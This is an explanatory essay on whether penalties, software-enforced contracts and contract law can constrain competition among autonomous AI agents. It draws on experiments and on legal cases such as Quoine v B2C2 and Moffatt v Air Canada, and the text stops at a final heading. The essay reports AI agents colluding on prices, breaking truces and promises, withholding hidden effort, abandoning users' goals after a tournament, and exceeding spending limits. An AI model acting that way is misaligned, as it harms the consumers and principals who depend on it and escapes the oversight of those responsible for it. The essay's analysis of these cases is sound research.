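# Whether law and enforcement can constrain competition among autonomous AI agents

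## What AI agents compete for, and what makes a rule hold

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, spending resources or dealing with others. Its user can give it a broad instruction and leave it to work unsupervised. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, which it could do only by buying, selling and bargaining. Agents that act for different people compete with each other. Contracts, property rights, monitoring, penalties and liability keep competition among humans and firms more or less within bounds, but whether they can do the same for AI agents is an open question.

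An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for. The developer makes the underlying model, and the deployer puts an agent built on it to work. The developer and deployer can be different firms, and the deployer is often also the principal. For example, a retailer that rents a model and uses it to buy stock is both deployer and principal. An instance is one running copy of a model. Copying software costs almost nothing, so an agent may consist of one instance or thousands, which makes agents hard to count and even harder to punish.

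Many agents work alongside each other without competing. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming system in which one agent plans, another executes the plan and a third reviews the result, all toward the same goal. Competition requires what the paper calls individualized objectives, which are goals an agent can keep pursuing when they conflict with those of other agents or the host platform.

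### Deals, shared services and customers

Some of the competition is over ordinary bargains. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a $100 budget, and had agents built on its Claude models trade the employees' belongings for a week in December 2025. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without asking the employees for approval. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, in the one market where the employees later exchanged the real goods.

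Anthropic ran three more markets alongside that one. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Comparing items that sold at least twice across the four markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One person's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when the seller's agent ran on Opus and $38 when it ran on Haiku. The participants were colleagues and volunteers, and Anthropic did not make the market especially adversarial, so Project Deal is better evidence that agents can close deals on their own than of how they behave under commercial pressure.

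Agents also draw on shared resources, such as computing power, access to data, and the limited number of requests a service will accept in an hour. GitHub (2026), the site where programmers store and share code, wrote in its availability report for May that its traffic was growing rapidly, largely because of AI-assisted and agentic programming, and that it had more than doubled its effective capacity in four months. It listed nine incidents of degraded service that month. GitHub does not blame agents for them (one began when a database migration coincided with the weekly traffic peak), so the report does not document competition over a quota. Such competition could develop, however, because each automated user gains from its own requests and bears only a small part of the slowdown they cause.

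Competition among AI agents for customers has so far been easiest to observe in simulation. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 managed competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to Reece (2026), who relays TechCrunch's account, Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. The cut gave Sol a chance at its rivals' customers and reduced its 65-cent margin by only one cent. All three models broke truces during the testing. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives Andon's count over all runs as 11 for Opus 5, two for GPT and one for Kimi.

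### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Undercutting a rival and overloading a shared server are different problems that need different remedies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures among groups of agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether their cooperation is desirable.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American convention of pulling right for an ambulance and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. This pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the training. The agents needed a common convention, and a fine would have done little because neither gained anything by blocking the road.

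Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, to mean any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another. It arises among agents whose goals differ but leave room for mutual gain. Their most everyday example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later. They also report results from GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would behave, but the mechanism predates all of them. When one party takes too much, the others respond by taking more, and the resource collapses sooner.

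Agents that collude cooperate in a way that harms people outside the group, as when sellers agree to keep prices high. Agents can collude without their developers intending it, because they may learn that it is profitable.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to recede as agents get better at communicating. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may make worse, because these problems come from the agents' goals. Making each agent perfectly faithful to its principal does not help if the principals' interests diverge. Law has always had to deal with both conflict and collusion among people.

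Enforcement has opposite aims in the two cases, though. Sol defected when it broke the price floor. To defect is to take an individually profitable action that breaks an agreement or harms the group. Sol's defection benefited anyone buying a drink. A mechanism that reliably holds agents to their promises will enforce a cartel just as well as a fair division of server time.

A conflict may also end in a settlement that no principal chose. The LessWrong post *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* quotes Anthropic research in which agents running the model Mythos 5 had conflicting orders for a shared codebase. They held a tournament to see whose application performed best, and the losers handed over the codebase and gave up on what their users had asked for. This settled the conflict peacefully, but whether the losing users should be bound by the result is a separate question.

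### Blocking an act or punishing it

A platform can prevent overuse by design, making it technically impossible. In its report for April 2026, GitHub describes request-rate limits that apply separately to each installation of an application, and in August it reported progress on load-shedding, which turns traffic away when the system is under strain. Such barriers work regardless of the agent's goals or who its principal is, but they can also block legitimate work. On May 5, a routine expansion of GitHub's own computing capacity hit an internal rate limit, and about 13.5% of the jobs that requested a standard machine failed.

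The alternative is to leave the act possible and sanction whoever breaks the rule, for example with a fine, suspension or exclusion. Lee and colleagues mention both approaches. They suggest caps on allocation or priority queues for scarce appointment slots that agents of well-resourced users might monopolise, and penalties for agents that spread misleading information about rivals. A platform can count bookings and refuse any above a cap, but a lie or a proposal to fix prices arrives as an ordinary message. When a platform cannot recognise a forbidden act as it happens, often the only option left is to punish it afterwards.

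A sanction also needs a target. It can target the agent, by suspending its account, or the principal, by fining the company that runs the agent in the hope that the company will change, restrain or withdraw it. The better target depends on who makes the decisions. Lee and colleagues argue that when trading algorithms rigidly execute strategies their firms have programmed, the market is a society of the firms, not of the algorithms. A rule for those algorithms can safely address the firm. The more an agent works out its own strategy, the less directly a fine on the principal affects the act it is supposed to prevent.

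### How large a penalty has to be

A small example shows what punishment has to achieve. Two agents, A and B, share a limited service. If both hold back, each earns 6. If only one overuses the service, that agent earns 9 and the other earns 1. If both overuse it, the service slows down and each earns 3. The table lists A's earnings first.

| | B holds back | B overuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
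| **A overuses** | 9, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A gets 9 by overusing and 6 by holding back. If B overuses, A gets 3 by overusing and 1 by holding back. A does better by overusing in either case, and so does B, so they end up with 3 each when they could have had 6 each. This is a social dilemma, in which each party gains by taking more but all are worse off if all do so. Better information about each other's plans would not help, because each does better by overusing whatever the other does.

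In the lopsided outcome, A earns 9 and B earns 1, for a total of 10, less than the 12 they would earn under mutual restraint. But as long as they cannot pay each other, no other cell of the table makes B better off without making A worse off. The outcome therefore does not count as conflict under Hammond and colleagues' definition, though a rule on fair use would still forbid it.

Now add a penalty F, which an overusing agent pays with probability p. An agent that cares only about its average earnings expects to lose p × F by overusing. If the other agent holds back, restraint is at least as good as overuse when

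6 ≥ 9 − p × F, that is, when p × F ≥ 3.

If the other agent overuses, the comparison is 1 ≥ 3 − p × F, and an expected penalty of 2 is enough. An expected penalty of 3 therefore covers both cases. The deterrence condition is that the probability of being penalized times the size of the penalty must at least equal the gain from the violation. With a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15, or slightly more for the agent to strictly prefer restraint.

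An expected penalty of 2.5 is too small to prevent overuse entirely. An agent still gains by overusing when its partner shows restraint (6.5, against 6 for restraint), but not when its partner overuses too (0.5 against 1). One agent will therefore probably overuse while the other shows restraint. A penalty that is too small can thus replace a dilemma that hurts both agents equally with an arrangement that favours whichever moves first.

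### What the condition takes for granted

The figure of 15 holds only if someone sees the violation, someone traces it to the right party, that party can pay, and whoever decides on the next act responds to the penalty. Later sections test each of these four assumptions.

Violations can be hard to detect because the injured party may not notice the harm. Nobody broke a rule in Project Deal, but people whose agents ran on the weaker model got measurably worse terms and still rated their deals as fair as everyone else did (4.06 against 4.05, on a scale where 4 means an even deal). An enforcement system that relies on complaints would have received none from them about unfair terms.

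Attribution means establishing which agent caused an outcome and which person or company answers for it. Its success rate is multiplied by the detection rate. If a monitor notices 40% of violations and investigators identify the culprit in half of those, the result is the 20% used in the example. A violation may also involve many instances acting together, as in the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

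Wrongly penalising agents that hold back reduces their incentive to do so. If this happens with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q) × F ≥ 3. With p at 20% and q at 5%, the penalty has to rise from 15 to 20. Automated enforcement does make such errors. On May 26 GitHub's account review system suspended the service account that the company's own automation product depends on, and no newly queued job could start for more than an hour and a half.

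A penalty also deters only to the extent that it can be collected. The penalty of 15 is larger than anything an agent can earn in a single round. Suppose the account behind the agent holds 9 and nobody else can be made to pay. At a 20% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is then 1.8, and overuse is again profitable whatever the other agent does. Lawyers call a party with too few assets to pay what it owes judgment-proof. Raising the fine would not help, so the remaining remedy would be to catch the agent more often, in at least one case out of three.

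The last assumption is the least familiar, because the law can usually take for granted that human offenders mind losing money. Hadfield and Koh compare training an agent to writing an incomplete contract, because the designer cannot specify in advance what the agent should do in every situation. The agent is optimising something, but nobody can be sure what. They cite experiments in which language models chose much as a textbook economic agent would, and an agent that chose this way would weigh a fine as one more cost. Other researchers they cite dispute whether the models have stable preferences at all. Both kinds of study predate the current models.

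Fining the principal does not remove the difficulty, since the principal still has to change what the agent does. In Project Deal, Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the prices it obtained, after controlling for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. That instruction concerned how the agent bargained, and a direct order to respect a quota might work better. But knowing about a rule does not ensure that an agent follows it. TechRepublic reports that in the vending simulation, Opus 5 at one point recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, but later moved towards similar coordination. Experiments can test whether a fine would have stopped it, and researchers have begun to try fines on agents.

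## Contracts that software enforces

A fine needs an authority to set it, catch the offender and collect the money. Two agents can do without much of that if they agree in advance that whichever breaks their bargain will pay the other. If a program that both have accepted makes the payment, neither has to trust the other to pay. This is a smart contract, an agreement written as code that carries out its own terms. Many smart contracts run on blockchains, but any platform can run one if it records what the agents do and controls the accounts they pay from.

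### Payments that change the game

In the shared-service example, agents A and B each earn 6 if both hold back and 3 if both overuse the service. If only one overuses it, that agent earns 9 and the other earns 1. Suppose they sign a contract that requires an agent to pay the other 4 if it alone overuses the service. If both overuse it, neither pays. The table again lists A's earnings first.

| | B holds back | B overuses |
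|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |
| **A overuses** | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A earns 6 by holding back and 5 by overusing. If B overuses, A earns 5 by holding back and 3 by overusing. Holding back is now A's best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both have a reason to sign, because they would earn 6 each with the contract and 3 each without it. If both act in their own interest, no payment takes place.

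The payment, like the expected fine, has to be larger than 3, which is what an agent gains by overusing against a restrained partner. Unlike a fine, the payment goes to the injured party, so an agent that holds back while its partner overuses ends up with 5 instead of 1.

The table assumes that the program detects every case of overuse. If it detects only a fraction p of cases, a payment of 4 deters a lone overuser when 4 × p ≥ 3, so the program must detect at least 75% of cases. As with a fine, raising the payment helps only as far as the overuser can pay it.

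A contract like this could also have enforced the sellers' price floor in the vending simulation, at the expense of everyone who bought a drink.

### When agents will find the right contract

The payment of 4 works because somebody chose it to fit the game. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) study whether self-interested agents would arrive at a suitable contract by themselves. They use Markov games, in which agents act over many steps and each act can change the situation they face next. The agents may agree to binding transfers of reward that take effect under conditions set in advance.

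The main theorem applies when the agents fully observe the game and the contracts available to them include the payments the situation calls for. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts is then socially optimal, meaning that it maximizes the agents' total reward. An equilibrium is a set of plans in which no agent can gain by changing only its own plan. It is subgame-perfect if this holds at every point the game could reach, so that no plan relies on an empty threat.

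When one agent proposes a contract, the others will refuse it if it leaves them worse off than having no contract. The proposer must give them at least what they would get without one, but it can keep the rest, so it does best by proposing the contract that makes the total payoff largest.

In the shared-service example, A could propose that B pay 3 whenever both hold back, that B pay 7 if B alone overuses the service, and that A pay 4 if A alone does. Holding back is still each agent's best choice whatever the other does. But A now earns 9 and B earns 3, which is what B would have earned without a contract. The total is 12, the maximum, and A takes the whole gain, which makes the right to propose valuable.

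Haupt and colleagues also ran experiments with agents that learn by trial and error, in settings ranging from single-move games to simulations of traffic, pollution management and a shared resource. A learning agent can judge a contract it is offered only if it has some idea of how play would go under it, so a richer set of contracts gives it more to explore. The researchers eased this problem with a training method adapted from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to handle several goals at once.

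### When the contract cannot cover every act

Both assumptions of the theorem are necessary. If the platform refuses to process payments above 2, an agent that overuses alone keeps at least 7. To make restraint as attractive, a contract would have to give each agent 7 when both hold back, but that totals 14 and only 12 is available, so no contract the agents could write would hold both of them back.

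A more common problem is that agents observe only part of the game. Haupt and colleagues find that a richer set of contracts still raises welfare in that case, but the highest possible total welfare is no longer guaranteed.

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) analyses what software-enforced contracts cannot do. A contract can treat two situations differently only if the software can tell them apart. A usage log might show the same thousand requests for an agent restoring a hospital's records and for one hoarding capacity. If the two cases call for different actions, the contract must still treat them the same way, so it will be wrong in at least one.

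Huang and colleagues prove that no contract can then eliminate the loss. Their proof relies on the assumption that, under any contract the agents could write, there are situations in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium. This is close to assuming the conclusion. They acknowledge that the assumption fails if a contract can cover everything relevant or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how often real situations fit the assumption.

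Their experiments test one common case, in which effort is hidden. Pairs of language models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the shared-service example. In an extended version, each agent chose whether to cooperate or defect and whether to make a high or low effort, but a contract could refer only to the first choice. The agents negotiated terms in ordinary language, and a separate coding agent wrote a program to enforce them. The five models tested included GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

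Agents instructed to maximise their own payoff cooperated 82% of the time under these enforced contracts but scored only 40% on reaching the best joint outcome. They did what the contract required but cut back on effort, which it did not cover. Their score was 60 percentage points lower than that of agents instructed to maximise the group's total. In the simpler game with no hidden effort, the gap was 16 points and could have been due to chance.

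Agents that received neither instruction needed much less enforcement. When effort was hidden, they scored an average of 9% without a contract, 89% with an unenforced one, and 87% with an enforced one. Enforcement made a large difference only to the selfish agents, which scored 10% with an unenforced contract and 39% with an enforced one. An agent that a business has told to maximise its profit is probably more like the selfish agents.

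Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should build agents that give weight to the welfare of others. Agents instructed to maximise the group's total scored close to 100%, with or without a contract, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even one defecting agent can cause such a group to collapse. A principal in a competitive market also has little reason to be the first to deploy an agent that gives up profit for its rivals' benefit.

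### CT-Bench: language models write their own contracts

Earlier work on contracts between learning agents typically fixed the form of the contract and let the agents bargain over a number in it. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, let language models negotiate more specific terms. Their benchmark, CT-Bench, is a two-player game on a four-by-four board. Both players start in the top-left corner and try to reach the bottom-right. To step onto a square, a player gives up one chip of that square's colour.

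Seven of the squares are red, seven are blue, and the start and goal are green. Red begins with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. A player scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left if it reaches the goal, and nothing otherwise. The players are not trying to beat each other, so a trade can benefit both.

The main experiments use a version in which players promise to pay for each other's later moves and can break those promises. This creates a hold-up problem, in which one party does its part first and the other can then refuse to deliver or demand better terms. Someone who pays a builder in advance for a house that will take a year to finish runs this risk. A builder usually has a reputation to protect, but an AI agent may not, because a user can start it for a single deal and shut it down afterwards.

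Wyse and colleagues used 80 boards. On 20 of them each player could reach the goal alone, and on another 20 each needed exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red could reach the goal alone but Blue needed Red's help. Six models (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models) played against copies of themselves and were instructed to care only about their own score.

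Without contracts, the players failed to honour 32% of the payments they had promised. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, the smaller of the two Qwen models.

In the contract experiments, the players had up to eight turns to negotiate before the first move. Another model, Qwen-3-235B, acted as judge. For the two kinds of contract written in code, it summarised the agreement in a structured form that both players had to accept. For the natural-language contract, it reread the whole negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the proposed move. The table shows the players' combined score as a share of the maximum, averaged over all models and boards.

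| Contract | What the players agree on | Who applies it | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Promises they can break | Nobody | 0.77 |
| Code, squares | Who pays for which square | Program | 0.89 |
| Code, points | Points to hand over on reaching the goal | Program | 0.78 |
| Natural language | Who pays for which square | Judge model | 0.75 |

Only the coded contract over squares raised the total by much. It moved the chips automatically, and a player that owed a chip it could not supply scored zero immediately. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 79% of games under this contract, compared with 61% without a contract and 46% with a natural-language one.

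Natural-language contracts did worse than no contract, which is surprising because their terms were about as good as those of the coded ones. Both kinds covered about 2.6 squares a game, but the players needed four chips from each other in total, so they had to arrange the rest through ordinary promises. Players with natural-language contracts accepted 0.7 such arrangements a game, half as many as players with coded contracts. They seem to have treated a partial contract as a complete one, since they cited it as a reason in 94% of their refusals, against 74% for players with coded contracts.

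The judge does not appear to be the cause. Wyse and colleagues found three errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, all involving a square close to one named in the contract. But that check covers only approvals, so it would not reveal moves the judge wrongly refused.

On the boards where only Blue needed help, the coded contract over squares raised Blue's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. This is the reverse of Haupt and colleagues' theory, in which the proposer takes the whole gain. Red always opened the negotiation and had the stronger position, yet in 49% of these contracts the players agreed to cover the same number of squares. A principal with the stronger agent would have had little reason to want such a contract.

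Bargaining over points was harsher. On 39% of the same boards, one player promised points to the other and was promised none in return. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red demanded 20 points for a single red chip and settled for 18. GPT-4.1 playing Red negotiated a net 12.9 points when the players could see each other's position and chips, and 5.1 when they could not.

The hold-up problem is clearest in a smaller set of games that paired different models. On boards where each player needed the other, Qwen-3-30B moved first and kept 6 of its 102 promises to GPT-4.1, which kept 34 of 43. Qwen took the chips it needed, finished and stopped cooperating. It averaged 51.5 points, and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. Even Qwen did better when the coded contract over squares forced it to keep its promises. Its average rose to 65.2, and GPT-4.1's rose to 48.5.

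These results come from a very simple environment with only two players, who met once and could not build up a reputation. Most models played each board only once under each type of contract. All six models are well behind current ones, which may negotiate better and may also be better at finding gaps in a contract.

### Facts that someone has to report

The program that enforces a CT-Bench contract also runs the game, so it has a full record of the moves and controls all the chips. But a contract to deliver goods or repair a machine depends on events outside the program, so someone has to report them to it. Programmers call the source of such reports an oracle. If a report is false, the program will still act on it.

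Suppose that B supplies the usage figures for the shared-service contract. B can hold back, report that A overused the service whatever A did, and collect 4 from A. If A also held back, B ends up with 10 and A with 2. If A overused the service, A ends up with 9 − 4 = 5. Since A pays either way, it does better by overusing, which is the behaviour the contract was supposed to prevent.

The platform that hosts the service is a better source, provided it has no stake in who pays. The agents could also hire an outside checker or require several independent sources to agree. None of these options removes the incentive to cheat. A party that stands to gain 4 from a false report can offer the checker up to 4 for it, so the deterrence condition also applies to the checker, which must expect to lose more than 4 by lying.

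Even an honest source can report only what it observes. For example, a platform may count an agent's requests accurately but be unable to tell whether the agent needed to make them.

### Events that nobody foresaw

Economists and lawyers have studied for decades why contracts leave gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that work to AI, mainly to the reward function, the formula that scores how well an AI system is doing. The problems it describes arise equally in contracts between agents.

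A complete contract would specify what each party owes in every possible situation. In practice, people fail to imagine some events and cannot describe others unambiguously. They also leave out terms that would cost too much to draft or enforce, and terms that depend on facts an enforcer could not verify.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but the parties presumably did not mean to require delivery after a hurricane destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. A program containing only those terms would penalise the seller for failing to deliver after the hurricane. It would also pay for rotten peas if its only evidence was a delivery receipt.

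In contracts between people, law and custom fill many of these gaps with implied terms. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate when they know more or because an adjudicator will have better information when a dispute arises. One party may also keep quiet about a known risk because mentioning it would reveal information that weakens its bargaining position.

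More capable agents could foresee more events and easily draft longer contracts, but they would also have to know what their principals would want in each case, and a principal's instructions have gaps too. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that a complete contract between a person and a language model is infeasible, partly because real applications have too many possible outcomes for anyone to specify the right response to each. An agent may therefore commit its principal to terms the principal would have rejected.

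Renegotiation could fix a contract that turns out badly, but the agents that Huang and colleagues tested seldom tried it. In a second set of experiments, groups of agents fished a shared pond and could agree on catch limits that a program would enforce. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds, and the program reduced their catch to the limit. But the limits were often far too low. When fish regrew at a fixed rate, selfish groups with enforced contracts scored 0.65 for efficiency, compared with 0.84 for groups with no contract, although their pond lasted somewhat longer (8.3 months against 6.2).

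The program worked as intended in these experiments, but the agreement it enforced was poor. When an enforced contract was provably inefficient, the agents renegotiated in only 12.2% of the affected rounds. Unenforced agreements did increase the total catch.

Translating an agreement into code can introduce further errors. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether their programs matched what the agents had agreed in words, though their impression was that models translate such clauses well. They took inspiration from the Ricardian contract, in which the binding agreement is a text in ordinary language and the code implements it as closely as possible. If the two differ, a court follows the text, assuming it would uphold an agreement between two AI agents at all.

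## Contracts that courts enforce

American lawmakers let simpler programs form contracts long before language models existed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (1999) drafted for the states to enact, covers deals between "electronic agents", programs that start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two of them can form a contract even if nobody knew what they were doing or what terms they reached. The law firm Proskauer, in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, reports that every state except New York has adopted the Act.

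### Contracts that no person reviewed

A contract normally requires both parties to intend a legal obligation, but when programs make a deal with each other, nobody intended that particular obligation. The drafters answer in their official comments that the intention comes from programming the machine and putting it to use. They had fairly mechanical cases in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts when preset conditions are met and a supplier's computer that confirms the order. But they also foresaw that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to read the definition accordingly.

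The carmaker has in effect approved each order in advance by choosing the conditions, but someone who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million has approved almost none of the deals that follow. Section 14 applies to both cases because it does not require preset conditions.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), adopted in July 2024 by the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws, takes the same approach. Under it, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it or because its terms are in computer code. The Model Law expressly covers systems that can respond differently to the same input, as language models do. It has legal force only in countries that enact it.

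These rules remove only one objection to a contract. A court can still refuse to enforce a deal because of its content, but a program that merely executes the terms cannot. If the sellers in the vending simulation had been American companies, Sol's rivals could not have sued it for undercutting the agreed $2.15, because courts do not enforce agreements to fix prices.

However, courts seldom cancel a contract just because one party bargained badly. In Anthropic's Project Deal, employees did not approve their agents' sales, and weaker models obtained worse prices, but neither fact would by itself have made the sales invalid.

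### An order above the spending limit

Suppose a retailer tells its agent to restock power tools and spend no more than $10,000 per order. A wholesaler's agent offers a discount on larger orders, and the retailer's agent agrees to buy tools for $14,000. The retailer refuses to pay.

If a human employee had placed the order, the common law of agency would determine the outcome. An employee has actual authority to do what the employer's words and conduct, reasonably understood, permit. The limit here rules out actual authority, though an instruction to spend "around $10,000" would make the question arguable.

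The retailer may still owe the money if the employee had apparent authority, meaning that the retailer's behaviour gave the wholesaler good reason to believe the employee could place such orders. Paying for two earlier orders of $13,000 without complaint would probably be enough. A private limit does not change this if the wholesaler has no reason to know about it. The employee's own assurance is not enough, because the belief must rest on something the retailer said or did. If the same rule applied to AI agents, an agent could not create authority for itself by claiming to have it.

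Participants in Project Deal all had the same known budget of $100. In a market like that, a seller who accepts an offer of $150 has reason to doubt that the buyer's agent is authorized to make it.

Even if the agent had neither kind of authority, the retailer can approve the purchase afterwards. This is called ratification, and the law then treats the order as authorised from the start. The retailer can ratify by saying so, or by selling the tools once it knows how they were bought. It has to accept the whole deal, so it cannot keep $10,000 worth of tools on the agreed terms and send back the rest. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a company founder whose customer-service software quoted wrong prices. He honoured them, which would count as ratification if the software had lacked authority to quote them.

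Agency law fits software awkwardly because it assumes the agent is a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* defines agency as a relationship to which both principal and agent consent. The National Conference and UNCITRAL avoid the difficulty by treating the program as a tool. Under article 7 of the Model Law, an action by an automated system counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another way to attribute it. An unexpected outcome does not by itself change the attribution.

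The choice of approach matters most when the retailer and wholesaler have never dealt with each other. Under agency law, the wholesaler has to show that the retailer did something that suggested the agent had authority. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the $14,000 order is the retailer's own act, and the spending limit helps the retailer only if some other rule excuses mistakes.

Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries may leave out, gives the retailer a narrow excuse. The wholesaler cannot rely on the order if the retailer could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the retailer did not expect it. An order for $14,000 at an ordinary price gives the wholesaler no reason to be suspicious, so the retailer would have to pay. If the agent had sent its spending limit with the order, the wholesaler should have known that the retailer did not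 expect it. But the retailer would still have to show that it could not reasonably have expected its agent to overspend, which becomes harder as more people learn that agents sometimes ignore their limits.

The American Act has an error rule too, but it mainly protects people who deal with machines. A customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website can undo the order if the site gave no chance to correct the error. The customer must also report the error promptly, return the goods as instructed and not have benefited from them. A retailer whose agent errs does not have this right, but it can undo the order if both sides had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, it followed the procedure, and the other side did not but would have caught the error if it had. Otherwise the retailer must rely on its contract and the general law of mistake. A confirmation message would do little to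 prevent overspending, because an agent that has decided to spend $14,000 will confirm the figure.

Unlike a human buyer, an AI agent also has nothing to pay with if it places an unauthorised order. When an employee orders without authority, the wholesaler can usually sue the employee for claiming to have it. If the retailer has to pay for the order, it can try to recover the money from the employee. When the buyer is an AI agent, the retailer may have a claim against the company that supplied it, but the Model Law leaves that claim to other law.

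### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

A party can sometimes escape a contract by showing that it made a serious mistake and that the other side knew about it. When two programs trade, it is not obvious who could have known. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide this question after a series of cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price.

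Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied most of the standing orders that kept trading going there. On April 13, 2017, it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed those orders. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so very few orders were left on Quoine's exchange. B2C2, a trading firm, had prepared for a shortage of orders by giving its own program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

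On April 19, Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the going rate, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and cancelled them, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because its customers had made a mistake. The court considered what B2C2's programmer knew, since the program always responded to the same input in the same way and could not develop responses of its own. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the mistake would have mattered if the programmer had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer,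 and had acted to take advantage of this. The trial court had considered only what he knew while writing the program, but the Court of Appeal also considered what he knew up to the moment of the trade. A majority of the judges rejected Quoine's argument, finding no mistake that would undo the contracts. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have recognised an obvious error.

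The majority's test works because a programmer who writes fixed rules has chosen the program's responses in advance. Nobody has done that for an agent built on a language model. The developer trained the model without knowing about the deal, and the deployer may have given the agent only a general goal. Suppose a seller's agent records in its log that the buyer's agent has misread a price by a factor of ten, and then accepts the offer. If no person read the log, a court that considered only human knowledge might uphold the sale. That would give deployers a reason not to read their logs, unless judges decided that deployers should have known what the logs contained.

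The problem remains under Article 8. Quoine's customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, but it is unclear what B2C2 "could reasonably be expected to have known" while its program traded unattended. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when a machine acts for it. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which it was used, but UNCITRAL decided to leave the matter to judges.

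### Answering for what an agent says

Companies have also tried to disown statements made by their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly said that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, and Air Canada then refused to refund the difference.

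Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

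In *Moffatt*, which is often cited as a ruling on AI agents, the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to give accurate information and Moffatt had reasonably relied on what its chatbot said. The case did not concern a contract that the chatbot had made. Air Canada cited its own contract terms in its defence but never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

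The tribunal's reasoning may also not apply as well to deals between agents. The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. A buyer's agent could have read both in seconds, so a court might expect more checking from it than from a grieving passenger.

### Legal penalties or software controls

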